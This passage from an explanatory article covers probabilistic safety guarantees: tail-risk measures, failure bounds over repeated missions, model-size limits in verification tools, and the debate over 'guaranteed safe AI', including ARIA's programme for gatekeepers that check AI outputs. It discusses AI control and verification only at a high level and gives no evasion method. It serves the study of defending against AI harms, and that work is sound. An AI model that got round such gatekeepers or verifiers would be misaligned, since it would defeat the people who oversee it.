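Safety is harder to prove for open-ended tasks. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, we would need a detailed model of what users do with the advice and a formal definition of harm, and people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the approach is unpromising for chatbots. For a power grid or a robot, the requirement can forbid a larger and simpler set of states without having to define harm in full. Because the requirement is written down, other people can inspect it and point out what is missing.

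### Averages and rare large losses

Suppose one system always costs 10, and another costs 1,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. Both have an expected cost of 10, so both meet the same budget. An average is a reasonable measure if the user can absorb the large loss and runs the system often. Over 10,000 independent runs, the first system costs 100,000 in total, and the second costs about the same, typically varying by about 10%.

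If a single loss of 1,000 would be ruinous, the user needs a requirement that distinguishes the two systems. It could limit the probability of a cost above 100, which is 0 for the first system and 0.01 for the second, or the average cost over the worst 1% of runs, which is 10 for the first and 1,000 for the second.

A budget on the average cost still limits the probability of large losses. If costs are never negative and average at most 10, the probability of a cost of 1,000 or more is at most 0.01, since a higher probability would push the average above 10. A floor on the average does not limit the probability of low-cost runs in the same way. For example, an attacker who breaks in immediately 99% of the time and otherwise needs 10,000 hours still takes 100 hours on average.

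### Repeated missions

Limiting the probability of failure to 0.001 per mission still allows a high probability of failure over many missions. If each of 1,000 independent missions fails with that probability, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Keeping that chance to 1% requires a limit of about 10^-5 per mission.

Unlike a measured failure rate, a worst-case bound holds in each mission whatever happened in the earlier ones, so 63% remains an upper limit even against an opponent who learns from mission to mission. This requires every mission to start afresh, as the model assumes. Suppose the four-digit lock allows three tries a day and keeps the same code. The bound of 3/10,000 is correct for the first day, and with a new random code each day it would give a 26% chance of a break-in over 1,000 days. But when the code stays the same, an attacker who remembers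 the codes already tried succeeds within 1,000 days with probability 30%, because the belief at the start of the second day is no longer the one used in the proof.

The user also has to know what event the bound applies to. The ACAS X figure of 6.92 × 10^-4 is for one encounter from the worst starting state, not for one flight. A thousand such encounters would have a 50% chance of at least one near collision, but most flights have no such encounter. Industrial standards often set limits as safety integrity levels, which specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that society should decide how many harmful events of each size it will accept per year. A limit per mission could be derived from those numbers.

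### When the worst case forbids too much

Adding choices to a model makes it more likely to include everything that can happen, but it also raises the worst-case value. An intruder that can outmanoeuvre the other aircraft could always force a near collision, so Cleaveland and colleagues had to cap its vertical acceleration. A similar problem arises in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which proposes blocking any DNA sequence whose proteins could help a virus enter human cells and acknowledges that this would also block some useful gene therapies.

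A planner that may act only on proved plans can therefore end up doing nothing, like the robot that always waits. Engineers can avoid this by restricting what the environment can do in the model, using evidence such as the known performance of an aircraft type, traffic rules that people follow, or measured probabilities. The user then has to trust each restriction. If the proof fails with one restriction but succeeds with a tighter one, the engineer at least knows which fact about the environment to establish.

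### How large a model can be

Each added component multiplies the number of states, so ten components with ten states each give 10^10 combinations. Storing one number for each combination takes 80 GB, not counting the transitions. The full board game that Volk and colleagues model has about 22,500 states, while a small version with two trees of two fruit each has 90.

| Analysis | States | What made it possible, or limited it |
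|---|---|---|
| Variants of the Bluetooth protocol | more than 10^10 | Markov chains with a very regular structure |
| ACAS X tables | 536 million | 40 steps and a purpose-built program |
| Verified interval iteration | 100 million | general MDPs, after unverified preparation |
| Certificates with a verified checker | about 10 million | larger models usually ran out of time |
| POMDP benchmark Crypt | 70,000 | few reachable beliefs |
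| POMDP benchmark Grid | 17 | many beliefs; the bounds did not meet |

The Bluetooth analysis stored its models as decision diagrams, which represent repeated structure only once. This was not enough for a simplified ACAS X model, which PRISM could load as a diagram but could not analyse. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou instead wrote a program that kept the values for only one time step in memory and recomputed transitions whenever it needed them. Even their simulator ran into a memory limit, because it had to hold the controller's table.

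Model size was still a bottleneck in September 2026, according to *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (2026). Checkers slow down sharply when a model does not fit in memory. Many tools first merge states that behave identically, which leaves the probabilities unchanged but does not shrink the model if no two states match. In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues described tool support for POMDPs and stochastic games as "in its infancy".

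### Demanding such guarantees of AI systems

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of AI systems above some level of risk should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees, as makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. Their proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that others can check. In the terms used for MDPs, these are the model, the bad states with their threshold, and the checker with its certificate. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm rather than a proof that harm is impossible.

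Proponents of safety guarantees cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Dickson draws the opposite lesson, because structural engineering models give estimates, not guarantees. Proofs that a drone cannot cause harm would be worth a great deal of money, and Dickson takes their absence as a sign that they are not practical. The ACAS X theorems come closer to such proofs than Dickson's argument suggests, but they depend on limits on an intruder aircraft's behavior that a real one might exceed.

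Hatfield-Dodds objects in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches the world. The usual answer is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. That is true, but the evidence for those assumptions still has to come from tests and measurements.

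The two sides disagree less about where the method applies. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends it for well-understood domains such as power grids and supply chains. Dickson would reply that the gravest threats involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model well enough. The defenders answer that secure infrastructure would limit the damage from many of those threats.

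Work on the proposal has moved towards software. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backs a programme with £59 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build support for deploying powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* explained that the programme had dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this work because general models were likely to acquire the necessary skills anyway.

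Ammann, the programme's new director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA has cancelled the planned second round of physical applications and is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Software is a natural place to start because code is already a formal object and the gap between model and system is smaller. Success there would therefore be weaker evidence about planners for robots or power grids.

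Learned world models could extend the method to systems that nobody can model by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn both a predictive model and a simpler version that a verifier can analyse, and measure the error between them. A bound proved on the simpler version would need a margin for that error and another for the difference between the learned model and the world.
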